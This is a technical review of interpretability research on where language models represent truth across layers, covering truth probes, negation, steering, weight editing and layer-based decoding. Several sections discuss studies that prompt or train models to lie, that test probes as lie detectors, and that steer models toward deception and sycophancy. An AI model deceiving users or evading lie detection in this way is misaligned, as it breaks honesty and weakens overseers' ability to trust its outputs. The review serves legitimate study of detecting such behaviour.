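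In *LayerCake*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) contrast the model with a disrupted version of itself. In the 32-layer LLaMA-2-7B, they disrupt attention to punctuation in layers 0 to 4 and to meaningful words in layers 5 to 16. In one example, the disruption changed the answer to a question about Japan's most popular sport from "Baseball" to "Sumo". Subtracting the disrupted prediction favours answers that depend on the blocked information. They report gains on several factuality benchmarks for LLaMA 2 and Llama 3 models. Like PruneCD, the method creates its contrast by disrupting early and middle layers, so its success does not depend on facts being added late.

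*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tested layer contrast on 200 wrong and 200 right answers that models gave with high confidence. Among 24 configurations, the best that kept at least 97 per cent of the right answers had a net gain of only 2 to 4 answers. Subtracting layer 31 of Mistral-7B isolates the last layer's contribution, which should help if that layer adds the missing facts. This corrected none of the errors and lost two right answers at one setting, and corrected three and lost six at a stronger setting.

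*The Alignment Paradox* argues that the failure occurs because intermediate layers hold no concentrated knowledge of rare facts, so subtracting them mostly adds noise. Chuang and colleagues had already listed DoLa's reliance on the model's internal knowledge as a limitation. Contrast cannot recover a fact that the model never learned, so these errors are stronger evidence about DoLa's usefulness than about when the model adds the facts it does know.

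## Does a readable and steerable middle layer show that the answer is settled there?

Probes can separate true statements from false ones in the middle layers, and interventions in those layers change the output. Inferring that the model settles its answer there requires three further assumptions. The probe must track truth rather than something that usually accompanies it, and the model must use what the probe detects. The layer where an added vector works best must also be the layer where the model normally settles its answer.

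Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, use an analogy to show how a probe can be accurate without revealing what a model believes. Someone has an uncle who is always wrong about share prices, so they ask him for a forecast and predict the opposite. Their predictions are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle, but he neither believes them nor trades on them.

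Levinstein and Herrmann adopt Harding's three conditions for saying that activations represent truth: the activations must carry information about truth, the model must use that information, and the activations must be capable of misrepresenting what is true. The third condition matters because a model that has learned a popular myth should represent the myth as true. Training a probe on correct labels penalises it for classifying the myth as true, so the training favours directions that match the facts over directions that match the model's mistakes.

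### The negation objection

Levinstein and Herrmann tested LLaMA-30B, which has 60 layers. They trained small neural networks as probes on plain statements about six topics, such as animals and cities, and tested them on a seventh, scientific facts. Accuracy was 81 to 83 per cent, depending on the layer. On negated versions of such facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", it fell to between 37 and 41 per cent. About half of these statements were true, so the probes did worse than guessing.

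Levinstein and Herrmann added the plain scientific facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training set, but accuracy on the negated facts rose only to between 53 and 60 per cent. They also tried contrast-consistent search, which requires the probabilities of a statement and its negation to add up to 1. At the last layer, the resulting probe had learned to detect negation, giving plain statements an average probability of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04.

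They argue that a probe can succeed on its training data by tracking a property such as "true and contains no negation" or "true and commonly believed". More training data can rule out some of these properties but not all, because researchers can label only statements they already know to be true or false.

One reply is that a model may represent both truth and a feature that depends on negation. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler proposed in 2024 that the activation for a statement is roughly

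$$h = \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

where $\mu$ is an average, $\tau$ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and $p$ is 1 for plain statements and −1 for negated ones. The direction $t_G$ separates true from false in both kinds of statement, while $t_P$ separates them in opposite ways.

The difference between true and false is then $2(t_G + t_P)$ for plain statements and $2(t_G - t_P)$ for negated ones. If $t_G$ and $t_P$ are at right angles, the cosine of the angle between these two differences is

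$$\frac{\lVert t_G\rVert^2 - \lVert t_P\rVert^2}{\lVert t_G\rVert^2 + \lVert t_P\rVert^2}$$

When $t_P$ is longer than $t_G$, the cosine is negative, and a probe trained on plain statements labels true negated statements as false and false ones as true. When the two are equally long, the differences are at right angles, and when $t_G$ is much longer, they point in nearly the same direction. Marks and Tegmark saw this sequence from earlier to later layers of LLaMA-2-13B.

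*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* tracks the two directions through the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 7, $t_P$ accounts for about 38 per cent of the truth-related variance and $t_G$ for about 10 per cent. At layer 12 each accounts for about 33 per cent, and by layer 16 $t_G$ accounts for more than $t_P$. If these shares are proportional to the squared lengths, the cosine is about −0.6 at layer 7 and 0 at layer 12. Bürger and colleagues analysed only layer 12, so the two-dimensional structure they described may be a transitional stage.

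The change may reflect how models handle negation. According to *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026), attention heads that support an answer in a plain prompt attend less to that answer's tokens when the prompt contains a negation, and the model promotes alternatives. In that case the model starts from an association and then corrects it, though the correction can be too weak. A probe in an early layer could be detecting the association before the model corrects it.

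This answers the objection for short statements about cities, but it does not fully explain the original result. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes were in layers 52, 56 and 60 of a 60-layer model, well past the depth at which the general direction becomes dominant in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their model was also older, their statements were more varied, and their probes were multi-layer networks, which can more easily fit patterns specific to the training topics. Nobody has shown which of these differences matters.

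### Recall, counting and arithmetic

The depth at which truth becomes readable also depends on what the model has to work out. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* compares nine tasks. Some require only recall, as in "The city of Paris is in France". Others require counting, as in "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five city names, or arithmetic, as in "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48".

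For the recall tasks, including negations and pairs of facts joined by "and", probes were almost perfect in the early to middle layers. For arithmetic and for counting over longer lists, truth became readable in much later layers. At layer 12, the AUROC for sums with one operation was only about 0.65. Probes did as well on counting over two cities as on recall, probably because the model could check the two facts separately. A list of three lowered the AUROC from nearly 1 to about 0.8.

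The direction did not transfer well between these tasks either. At layer 25, a probe trained on the two-city lists scored 0.57 on the five-city lists, while one trained on the five-city lists scored 0.82. So the activations contained some information about the right count, in a direction the first probe had not learned. The harder statements are also longer, and the study did not check whether the model could judge them correctly, so some of the weak separation may come from the model's mistakes.

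These results suggest that a truth probe works once the model has done the computation a statement requires. If so, Llama-3.1-8B finishes this computation at roughly layer 14 for simple facts, but not for all statements.

The prompt also affected the directions. When "Is the following correct?" came before the statement and "Answer:" came after it, the directions for the recall tasks were almost at right angles to those learned from the bare statements. Without "Answer:", they were close to the bare-statement directions. One possible reason is that a model about to answer a question also represents the answer it will give, and the probe picks that up.

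### Belief or intended answer

Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, separated the truth of a statement from the model's output by telling models to lie. They asked each model to judge statements "True" or "False" under three system prompts, which told it to be honest, told it to be deceptive, or gave no such instruction. On plain statements, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy fell from 97 per cent with the honest prompt to 10 per cent with the deceptive one. Mistral-7B still judged 92 per cent of plain statements correctly with the deceptive prompt.

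They then trained linear probes on the activations just before the verdict to predict the answer the model had been told to give. The probes worked under all three prompts. Accuracy peaked near layer 14 of 32 in Llama and layer 21 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B, about the depth where truth probes do best.

Long and colleagues infer that the model keeps the facts intact and that later layers switch the verdict. However, with only two possible verdicts, the instructed lie is always the opposite of the truth. If a probe gives a statement a probability $\sigma(\theta \cdot x + b)$ of being true, the probability that the instructed answer is "True" is

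$$1 - \sigma(\theta \cdot x + b) = \sigma(-\theta \cdot x - b)$$

This is the same probe with its signs reversed. Long and colleagues trained a separate probe for each prompt, so the one for the deceptive prompt would be equally accurate whether the layer held the truth, the planned lie or both. They also write that a single plane predicts the instructed answer under all three prompts. If so, the plane must track the planned output, since a plane that tracked truth would predict the opposite of the instructed answer under the deceptive prompt.

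A second analysis gives some evidence of when the instruction takes effect. Long and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which break an activation down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. In Llama, the average features under the honest and deceptive prompts diverged sharply between layers 10 and 16, while those under the honest and neutral prompts stayed very similar. Some divergence is expected because the deceptive prompt contains different words. Still, the instruction had clearly changed the activations by the middle layers, so the model might already be preparing a false answer there. Causal tests could have distinguished this from a late switch, but Long and colleagues ran none.

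A better test is to train a probe on honest answers and apply it to dishonest ones. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) reports that, in a two-option task, a probe scored 0.985 when trained and tested on answers that concealed the truth, but fell to chance when trained on honest ones. Another readout, based on contrasts between items, passed the test. Offering more than two options also helps, because the right answer is then not just the opposite of the lie.

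The test requires a separate measure of what the model believes. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* samples five answers from the model's default assistant persona, which has no incentive to lie. If the answers agree, it treats them as the model's "default belief", and it keeps only questions on which that belief is correct. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) used models trained to say the opposite of what they verifiably believe. Across 31 models prompted to lie, activation-based lie detectors worked better on more capable models, but they did much worse on the models trained to lie. Cooney and colleagues conclude that such detectors cannot support confident claims about belief.

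If a middle-layer probe detected the model's planned output, that would suggest the answer was already settled by that layer. But the same probe could not also show that the model represented the truth while giving a false answer, which is the claim that most interests researchers who work on steering.

Probes on finished answers, such as those of Li and colleagues, are less exposed to this problem because the model isn't asked to judge whether the answer is true. These studies still need to rule out other explanations, such as the probe detecting how common or plausible the answer is.

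### Why steering can work before the decision

Inference-time intervention and the experiments by Marks and Tegmark show that adding vectors before the late layers can change a model's output. This can happen even if the answer isn't settled by that point, because the later layers can still use the added vector.

For example, suppose the late layers add 1.5 to the score of "Seattle" because it is the best-known city in Washington, and 1 to the score of "Olympia" by recalling the capital. The model answers "Seattle". Now suppose a vector added at a middle layer doubles the strength of the later recall step. The score of "Olympia" rises to 2, so the model answers "Olympia". The same vector would help "Salem" in a prompt about Oregon. Steering at the middle layer works in both cases, although none of these cities had a score when the vector was added.

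A vector added after the last layer cannot do this. Leaving normalization aside, it changes the scores by

$$\Delta = \alpha\, v\, W_U$$

which is the same for every question. It can make "not" or "I" more likely everywhere, but it cannot favour "Olympia" in one prompt and "Salem" in another. A fixed truth vector should therefore work poorly at the very end of a model on open questions, wherever the model makes its choices. A true-or-false task is different because the same two words serve for every statement, so a late vector could simply favour "TRUE".

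Vectors that represent a particular answer can work very well in late layers, as Rana's did. So the best layer for steering depends on what the vector represents as well as on how the model computes its answer.

The best layers for reading and steering can also be far apart. Bajwa and Poesio (2026) tested all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for three behaviours in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*. They measured steering by how far it moved the model's yes-or-no verdict on whether a text showed the behaviour.

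| Behaviour | Best layer for detection | Best five layers for steering |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 12 | 11–15 |
| Sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim) | 19 | 6–10 |
| Awareness that the stakes are high | 20 | 6–10 |

Steering and detection work best at the same layer for deception, but for the other two behaviours, steering works best about ten layers earlier than detection. None of these behaviours is factual recall, but the results show that we cannot infer the best layer for one purpose from the best layer for the other.

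### Many places where a change works

A successful intervention in one place is weak evidence that the answer is settled there if intervening elsewhere can produce the same result. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, repeated inference-time intervention on Alpaca-7B, intervening on 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads. With the method's usual vectors, the heads with the most accurate probes did much better than 16 random sets of heads, which looks like good evidence that those heads are special.

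But the comparison favours the selected heads, because the same activations determine which heads the method selects and which vectors it adds. At a head where the two classes barely differ, the estimated vector is mostly noise. Wang and Veitch therefore used pairs of true and false answers to train the best edit they could find for each set of heads. With these edits, random heads often worked as well as the selected ones, and both came close to fine-tuning that could use every head. They then tried 24 heads one at a time. Five did about as well alone, and none of them had high probe accuracy.

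Their edit to a layer has the form

$$\langle a, o \rangle\, W b$$

where $o$ contains the outputs of all the heads in the layer, $W$ maps them into the residual stream, and $a$ and $b$ are learned vectors. Wang and Veitch restricted $b$ to the chosen heads, but not $a$. The strength of an edit at a random head can therefore depend on information from the rest of the layer. The experiment does not show that a random head contains enough information by itself, but it does show that the place where one writes the change need not be special.

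Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found a similar gap for changes to a model's weights. They took 652 facts that the 28-layer GPT-J knew and located each one with Meng and colleagues' noise-and-restore method. They then used ROME, an editing method also from Meng and colleagues, to make the model give a false answer, for example that a university in Madrid is in Sweden. An edit's score is the share of the possible increase in the false answer's probability that it achieved:

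$$\frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

Localization was a poor guide to where edits work best. At layer 6, the usual place to edit, the correlation between how well restoring activations recovered a fact and how well an edit worked was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The edit layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in edit scores, and adding the localization result raised this to 94.8 per cent.

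Part of the reason may be that ROME's average score was above 96 per cent at every tested layer except the last, which leaves little variation for localization to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. In those tests, the choice of layer explained much less of the variation, 58.5 per cent on average, and localization still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

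They suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that the model accumulates in earlier or later layers. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They do not conclude that localization is wrong. Localization identifies where a model carries a fact in ordinary use, while editing shows where an intervention can change its output. The same distinction applies to truth directions: a middle layer could be where the model normally represents truth, but successful steering there would not establish that.

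### Detection and suppression in larger models

In *Adaptive Activation Cancellation for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues (2026) argue that as models grow, the signal that a probe detects becomes clearer but false answers become harder to prevent. If the signal caused the false answers, a clearer signal should make them easier to prevent. The team trained probes to detect false answers to TruthfulQA questions, and the probes worked best about halfway through each of three models. They then damped the 50 entries of the residual stream that the probe most associated with hallucination. Selectivity is the drop in the probe's confidence on hallucinated answers divided by the change on sound ones.

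| | OPT-125M | Phi-3-mini | LLaMA 3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.16 billion | 3.8 billion | 8 billion |
| AUROC at the best layer | 0.754 | 0.888 | 0.898 |
| Best selectivity, edits after the model had run | 4.20 | 1.72 | 5.58 |
| Gain in accuracy, edits during generation | 2.0 points | 0.7 points | 0.7 points |

Detection improved with model size, but the evidence that suppression becomes harder is weak. Selectivity fell in the mid-sized model but was highest in the largest. The accuracy gains shrank, but Yocam and colleagues evaluated them on only 150 of 600 examples, so 2.0 points is three examples and 0.7 points is one. The intervention also changed a smaller share of the residual stream in the larger model, since fifty entries are 6.5 per cent of it in OPT-125M and 1.2 per cent in LLaMA 3-8B.

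Selectivity did not predict any change in accuracy. Yocam and colleagues made those edits after the model had already computed its token probabilities, so the edits could change the probe's output but not the model's answer. In LLaMA 3-8B, damping during generation raised MC1 from 29 to 33 per cent on 100 questions, while a version of DoLa raised it by 8 points.

### Controls for steering experiments

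The basic control is a random vector strong enough to disturb the model as much as the truth vector does. Li and colleagues' random vector was not that strong. Given Wang and Veitch's results, a second control is also needed, in which the researcher picks locations at random and finds the best edit for each one.

Researchers should also test a likelihood direction like Marks and Tegmark's on statements whose likelihood doesn't match their truth, such as negated ones. A truth direction should then move the model's verdict the right way, while the likelihood direction should fail to do so.

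Gao's steering experiments lacked a full layer sweep, which would estimate a direction separately at each layer and compare them using shifts of equal relative size. Reading and steering need separate sweeps. Researchers should also pick the best layer on different data from those they use to report its score, because the best of 32 noisy results will look good by chance. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* accounts for this by shuffling the labels many times and taking the best layer each time, so the chance baseline also reflects choosing the best layer.

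Probing and steering can both work much less well on unseen datasets. Three of Bajwa and Poesio's five deception probes had an AUROC of 1.000 on held-out examples in the training format, but on role-playing scenes in which a character has a reason to lie, the best of the five scored 0.706. At double strength, their difference-in-means vector moved the model's verdict by 1.53 times the normal gap between deceptive and honest texts in the training format, but by only 0.35 times the gap on the role-playing scenes.

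Finally, the model should write its own answers. Wang and Veitch found that the heads with accurate probes kept a slight advantage on multiple choice but had none on written answers. Bajwa and Poesio measured both a verdict and written replies. Another AI model rated how strongly each reply showed the behaviour, on a scale from 1 to 10. On real conversations, steering towards high stakes moved the verdict by 1.34 times the normal gap, but the rating rose only from 1.67 to 2.38. On arithmetic questions, steering towards sycophancy at normal strength moved the verdict the wrong way by 0.92 times the gap, while the rating rose from about 1 to 9.42. Each rating is an average over only 24 replies, and the arithmetic replies had also become much less coherent, so their high rating may partly reflect damage to the text.

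## When a model answers wrongly, was the true answer lost late or never favoured?

A model that names Seattle as the capital of Washington State may have ranked "Olympia" first at layer 20 and dropped it by layer 32, or it may never have ranked "Olympia" first. If the late layers add factual knowledge, the final layer should usually give the most truthful answers, and stopping earlier should give worse ones. If the middle layers compute the true answer, the late layers should sometimes lose it. If recall happens in stages, an error can arise at any of them, so no single layer should give the most truthful answer to every question.

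### Late layers and false demonstrations

The clearest case of late loss comes from prompts that contain mistakes. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave 11 models up to 40 worked examples of a classification task, such as judging the sentiment of a sentence, followed by a new case. The labels were correct in some prompts and consistently swapped in others, so that, for example, every positive sentence was labelled "negative". The logit lens showed which label each layer favoured.

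In the 28-layer GPT-J, accuracy was similar for both kinds of prompt up to about layer 13, then rose with correct labels and fell with swapped ones. To find the cause, Halawi and colleagues switched off parts of the network after layer 16. The table shows average accuracy over 14 datasets.

| GPT-J | Swapped labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 37.4 | 65.5 |
| Without late layers | 47.7 | 64.0 |
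| Without late attention heads | 47.6 | 64.5 |
| Without late MLPs | 38.0 | 65.8 |

The late attention heads account for almost all of the effect. Some attend to and copy the labels of similar earlier examples. Removing five such heads closed 38.9 per cent of the accuracy gap between the two kinds of prompt.

The size of the effect varies between models. Switching off the late layers gained 2.7 points in GPT-2 XL but only 0.9 in GPT-NeoX, where the gain was smaller than the standard error. In Llama-2-7B, however, the prediction at layer 19 beat the final one on all 14 datasets. Picking layer 19 after seeing the results would exaggerate its advantage, but that alone is unlikely to make it better on every dataset.

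These results, which include an intervention, are real evidence that late layers can override a correct answer. But the tasks involve little recall of facts, and a model that copies the swapped labels is following the pattern in its prompt. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) supports this reading. It finds that when every sum in a prompt is one too high, models first compute the ordinary answer and then apply the change inferred from the examples. It describes a similar two-step process for the false demonstrations and identifies two further groups of heads involved. If so, removing the copying heads could also damage a useful ability to pick up new rules.

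*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) uses the logit lens to look for the point where models suppress the right answer when counting characters. The answer to this task also has to come from the prompt. Neither line of work shows how often late layers override a remembered fact when nothing in the prompt is misleading.

### Scoring every answer at every layer

Ranade (2026), in *TRACE*, addresses ordinary wrong answers directly. The method takes a question and a list of candidate answers, and uses the logit lens to score each candidate at each layer. If candidate $i$ consists of the tokens $v_{i,1}, \dots, v_{i,m_i}$, its score at layer $\ell$ is

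$$s_{\ell,i} = \frac{1}{m_i}\sum_{t=1}^{m_i} \log p_\ell(v_{i,t})$$

where $p_\ell$ is the lens's distribution at the position from which the model predicts that token. This is FACTOR's length-adjusted score, computed at every layer instead of only the last. It requires the candidates in advance, so TRACE can re-rank a list of answers but cannot write one.

Ranade describes three patterns of error, each with an example.

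| Path of the answer labelled true | Question | Labelled true | Final layer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leads almost throughout, loses at the end | Are a gin and tonic and a Paloma both cocktails based on tequila? | yes | not both drinks |
| Strongest in the earliest layers, then fades | Where was Vestfold born? | Vestfold | born in Oslo |
| Leads at an intermediate layer, among several active rivals | What tastes so good that cats ask for it by name? | cats can't ask | catnip |

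Either the label or the description of the question in the cocktail example must be wrong. A gin and tonic is based on gin, so "yes" is false, and the late layers moved away from a wrong answer. The Vestfold question is also garbled, since Vestfold is a Norwegian county.

### How TRACE picks a correction

TRACE first checks whether the candidates compete along a single line. For each layer in the upper half of the model, it subtracts the average score from every candidate's score, since only differences affect the ranking. It then measures how many independent directions these differences take:

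$$d_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

Here each $\lambda_j$ is the amount of variation along one direction. If all the variation lies along one direction, $d_{\mathrm{eff}}$ is 1. If it splits 9 to 1 between two directions, $d_{\mathrm{eff}}$ is 100/82, about 1.22. With only two candidates, $d_{\mathrm{eff}}$ is always 1, because one can gain only what the other loses.

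When $d_{\mathrm{eff}}$ exceeds 1.0015, TRACE finds the layer with the largest gap between its top two candidates relative to its overall uncertainty. It uses that layer's top candidate if the final layer's prediction is uncertain and some layer in the upper half of the model has a gap at least 2.7 times the final layer's.

In the remaining cases, the correction depends on the model. Ranade computes a ratio from each model's weights, meant to show whether its late layers strengthen earlier evidence or drift away from it. For the nine models with a ratio above 1, TRACE builds a second set of scores $t$ by blending the final logits with those of earlier layers. If $t$ separates the top two candidates more clearly than the final scores $b$ do, TRACE ranks by $t$ when it raises the final layer's favourite, and otherwise by

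$$2b - t = b + (b - t)$$

This is a form of layer contrast, so the method relies on the blended layers for some questions and subtracts them for others. For the other six models, it goes back to the layer 0 scores whenever the final layer's best candidate has an average log-probability per token below −1.

### Where the gains come from

Ranade tested 15 models on TruthfulQA and two parts of HaluEval, a benchmark of hallucinated text. HaluEval-QA pairs a correct answer with a false one, and HaluEval-Sum does the same for summaries. TRACE improved MC1 and MC2 in all 45 combinations of model and benchmark, by 12.26 and 8.65 points on average. These are the MC1 averages over the 15 models:

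| Benchmark | Candidates | Final layer | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | up to 13 | 29.8 | 36.5 |
| HaluEval-QA | 2 | 65.5 | 78.5 |
| HaluEval-Sum | 2 | 36.7 | 53.7 |

The largest gain is on HaluEval-Sum, where guessing would score 50. Thirteen of the 15 models started below that, so something about the false summaries, perhaps their style, made them more probable than the true ones. TRACE raised the average by 17 points, but 13 of those only brought it up to chance. The benchmark also tests faithfulness to a supplied text more than memory.

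The TruthfulQA gain of 6.7 points is more relevant to recall. Almost all of it comes from adopting another layer's leading answer, which TRACE did on 37 per cent of the questions, for a net gain of about one right answer per six changes. The other changes either replaced one wrong answer with another or gained and lost right answers in equal numbers. So a clear lead at an earlier layer is only a weak sign that the leading answer is true.

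All 45 combinations improved with the same settings, which is a strength. But the sweeps of those settings used the same 45 combinations, and setting the threshold for $d_{\mathrm{eff}}$ at exactly 1 made five of them worse. A test on new benchmarks would show how much the consistent improvement depends on the chosen values.

### Support before the model has read the question

At layer 0, the residual stream contains only the current token's embedding, because attention has not yet added information from other tokens. The score of a candidate's first token therefore depends only on the last token of the prompt, and the score of each later token depends only on the token before it. If two questions end in the same token, every candidate gets the same layer-0 score for both.

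Ranade acknowledges that this layer "reads the input token rather than evolved candidate evidence" and excludes it from other parts of the method, but uses it as the fallback for six models. Without the fallback, the mean gain over all 45 combinations drops from 12.26 to 9.82 points. Only those six models use it, so it must supply about 6.1 points of their 8.5-point average gain. That portion must come from the wording of the candidates rather than from facts the models recalled, and on HaluEval-Sum even an uninformative score would help a model that starts below 50 per cent.

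The early support for "Vestfold" probably has a similar explanation. If the question contains the word, as its description implies, attention in the first few layers can copy it to the position where the lens is applied. Plain lens readings often favour input tokens, as the tests of BLOOM and OPT-125M showed. One could test this explanation by asking about a person born elsewhere while keeping "Vestfold" in the question. If the word still led in the early layers, its lead would be unrelated to birthplaces.

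Wording may also explain some of the leads at intermediate layers. In one example, the true answer leads in Qwen3-14B from layer 0 to layer 39 and falls behind "21 years old" only at the end. Its lead began before the model could use the question. On a question about the personality of people born in the Year of the Snake, all 15 models end up favouring a stereotype. TRACE recovers "Chinese zodiac signs are not correlated with personality traits" in 12 of them, in some cases from layer 3, less than 4 per cent of the way through the 80-layer Llama-3.3-70B.

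The model is unlikely to have rejected astrology by then. The true answer is a full sentence with several easily predicted words, which raise its average score. A better comparison would add the false candidate "Chinese zodiac signs are correlated with personality traits", which has nearly the same wording. Wording is a serious concern especially on TruthfulQA, because a decision tree could pick most of the right answers without seeing the questions.

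### Truth signals with and without the question

Probes can also be used to trace errors, and they don't require a list of candidates. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) shows why a probe flagging a model's answer as false often does not imply that the model had the true answer and lost it.

Luo and colleagues trained linear probes to detect false answers that 12 models had written to questions from four datasets. For each answer, they then blocked attention to the key words of the question, such as "South Carolina" and "capital", in every layer up to the probe's. They call the cases where the probe's output changed from true to false, or the reverse, question-anchored, and the rest answer-anchored.

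Sorting cases by whether the verdict flips guarantees some difference between the groups, so two other tests matter more. The first replaced the question's key words with those of another question, so that a right answer became wrong. The probe's verdict changed much more often for question-anchored cases than for the others. The second test removed the question and ran the model on the answer alone. The probe's output shifted substantially for question-anchored cases but barely for the rest.

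In an answer-anchored case, the probe may be detecting signs of guessing, such as a vague phrase or an unusual name. It cannot be comparing the answer with the right one, because nobody can tell whether "It is Columbia" is correct without knowing the question. Answer-anchored cases involved less popular subjects, and the models answered them less accurately. This suggests that many of the errors concern facts the models never learned or cannot retrieve, so the late layers had no true answer to discard.

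Separating the two groups also improved detection. On the four datasets, an ordinary probe on Llama-3-8B had an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.89, while a version that adjusted attention to the question according to the predicted group reached 0.79 to 0.94. Luo and colleagues chose the best layer on a held-out validation split rather than on the test data. The probes were applied to finished answers, so they do not show at which layer the model chose the wrong word.

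### Disagreement between middle layers

CoCoA, a decoding method by Subbalakshmi, Ujjal and colleagues (2026), in *Listen to the Layers*, rests on the idea that a failed recall leaves the middle layers unstable. At points where several next tokens are plausible, the model writes a short continuation from each. CoCoA averages each continuation's activations at every middle layer and measures how much the average changes direction from one layer to the next. In its main version, it then picks the continuation $S$ with the highest value of

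$$\log p(S)\,\big[1 + \alpha D(S)\big]$$

where $D$ is the average disagreement and $\alpha$ the strength of the penalty. Suppose two continuations have log-probabilities of −1.0 and −1.1 and disagreements of 0.3 and 0.1. With $\alpha = 1$, their scores are −1.30 and −1.21, so CoCoA picks the slightly less probable but more stable one.

The table shows how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct performed on written answers to TruthfulQA. With $\alpha = 0$, the method still compares whole continuations but ignores disagreement.

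| | Truthful | Refusals | True-times-informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 66.0 | 13.5 | 37.8 |
| CoCoA, $\alpha = 0$ | 76.3 | 23.3 | 42.2 |
| CoCoA, $\alpha = 1$ | 80.0 | 22.1 | 50.2 |

About 10 of the 14 points gained in truthfulness came without the signal from the layers, and refusals rose by a similar amount. The signal added the remaining 4 points. It also added 8 points to the combined score, mainly by making answers more informative. The signal did not help everywhere. In Qwen2.5-32B the combined score fell from 52.2 to 51.9, and in the Llama model MC1 rose from 39.4 to 45.0 while MC2 fell from 58.8 to 52.8.

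Subbalakshmi and colleagues chose the middle third of the layers based on earlier research, then compared it with other ranges on TruthfulQA itself. For the Llama model, layers 10 to 21 scored 48.1 on the combined measure, though the paper elsewhere reports 50.2 for the same settings. Using all layers scored 42.8, and narrower middle ranges scored 45 to 46. They did not test the late layers alone, so the comparison does not show that disagreement is most informative in the middle layers.

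Instability also doesn't show what happened to the true answer. The model might have failed to retrieve anything, or been split between two cities. A popular myth could be quite stable across the middle layers, in which case CoCoA would favour it.

### Four kinds of error

These studies mix errors that have different causes. Four kinds are worth separating:

| Kind of error | What one would expect to find inside the model | What could help |
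|---|---|---|
| Fact never learned | No link from the subject to the true answer at any layer | Supplying a document, further training, or declining to answer |
| Fact not retrieved | The true answer available at the subject or in another prompt, but not at the last position | Reasoning before answering, or a prompt closer to the original text |
| Wrong rival retrieved | The rival ahead of the true answer from the time both appear | Re-ranking or layer contrast, if the true answer grows faster or more steadily |
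| Right answer overridden | The true answer ahead and in use, then overtaken | Removing the misleading text, or the late heads that copy it |

The best figures on frequency come from a study of models' behaviour rather than their layers. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when given the passage that originally preceded it. It counted the fact as known if the model also answered four questions about it, two of which gave the answer and asked for the subject.

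Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5 encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts. Models at this level still failed to recall 26 to 34 per cent when answering immediately, and 11 to 12 per cent when allowed to reason first. In GPT-5.2, more than 70 per cent of the failures involved facts the model had encoded. Reasoning recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that models had encoded but could not recall directly, and a far smaller share of those they had not encoded.

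These numbers depend on an uneven standard, because a fact needs only one success to count as encoded but four to count as known. They also come from much larger models than most of the layer studies use. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that were neither encoded nor known fell from 85 per cent at 1 billion parameters to 23 per cent at 27 billion. In a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters, many of the errors probably occur because the model lacks the fact, and reading the answer from a different layer can't fix them.

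Rare facts show the difference between storage and recall. Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 94.5 per cent of facts from the least visited pages and 99.5 per cent of those from the most visited. It directly recalled only 63.3 per cent of the encoded rare facts, against 84.6 per cent of the encoded popular ones. Reverse questions were harder than direct ones for nearly every model, but no harder when the models could choose from a list. Failure to recall stored facts may explain part of the gap that Li and colleagues found between their probe's accuracy and the model's own, and such a gap can appear without any late layer discarding information.

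Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, likewise found wrong answers to questions the model knew how to answer in every model and dataset they examined, though the questions differed between models. Neither study can show whether the model failed to retrieve a fact, retrieved a competing one, or overrode the right answer.

Sampling a model's answer repeatedly gives some evidence about why it is wrong. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) separates questions that a model usually gets right from those on which it keeps giving the same wrong answer but occasionally the right one, and those on which its answers vary widely. A persistent wrong answer suggests that another answer competes strongly with the true one, while scattered answers suggest a missing fact or failed retrieval. But sampling can't show whether a wrong answer led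 from the start or overtook the true one in the last layers, because both would produce the same samples.

### How often late layers do harm

To establish an override, a researcher has to show that the true answer led at an earlier layer and that later components removed it. The lens can show only the first. Halawi and colleagues showed the second by switching off late heads. Ranade did not intervene in the computation, so the late-loss examples in *TRACE* remain possible overrides.

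Late layers also correct some wrong answers. In the multiple-choice tests by Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, the later layers corrected far more of Llama-3.1-8B's answers than they made wrong, and barely changed Qwen3-4B's accuracy. Even in GPT-J, the late layers added 1.5 points when the demonstrations were correct. In these tests, late layers substantially reduced accuracy only when the prompt was misleading.

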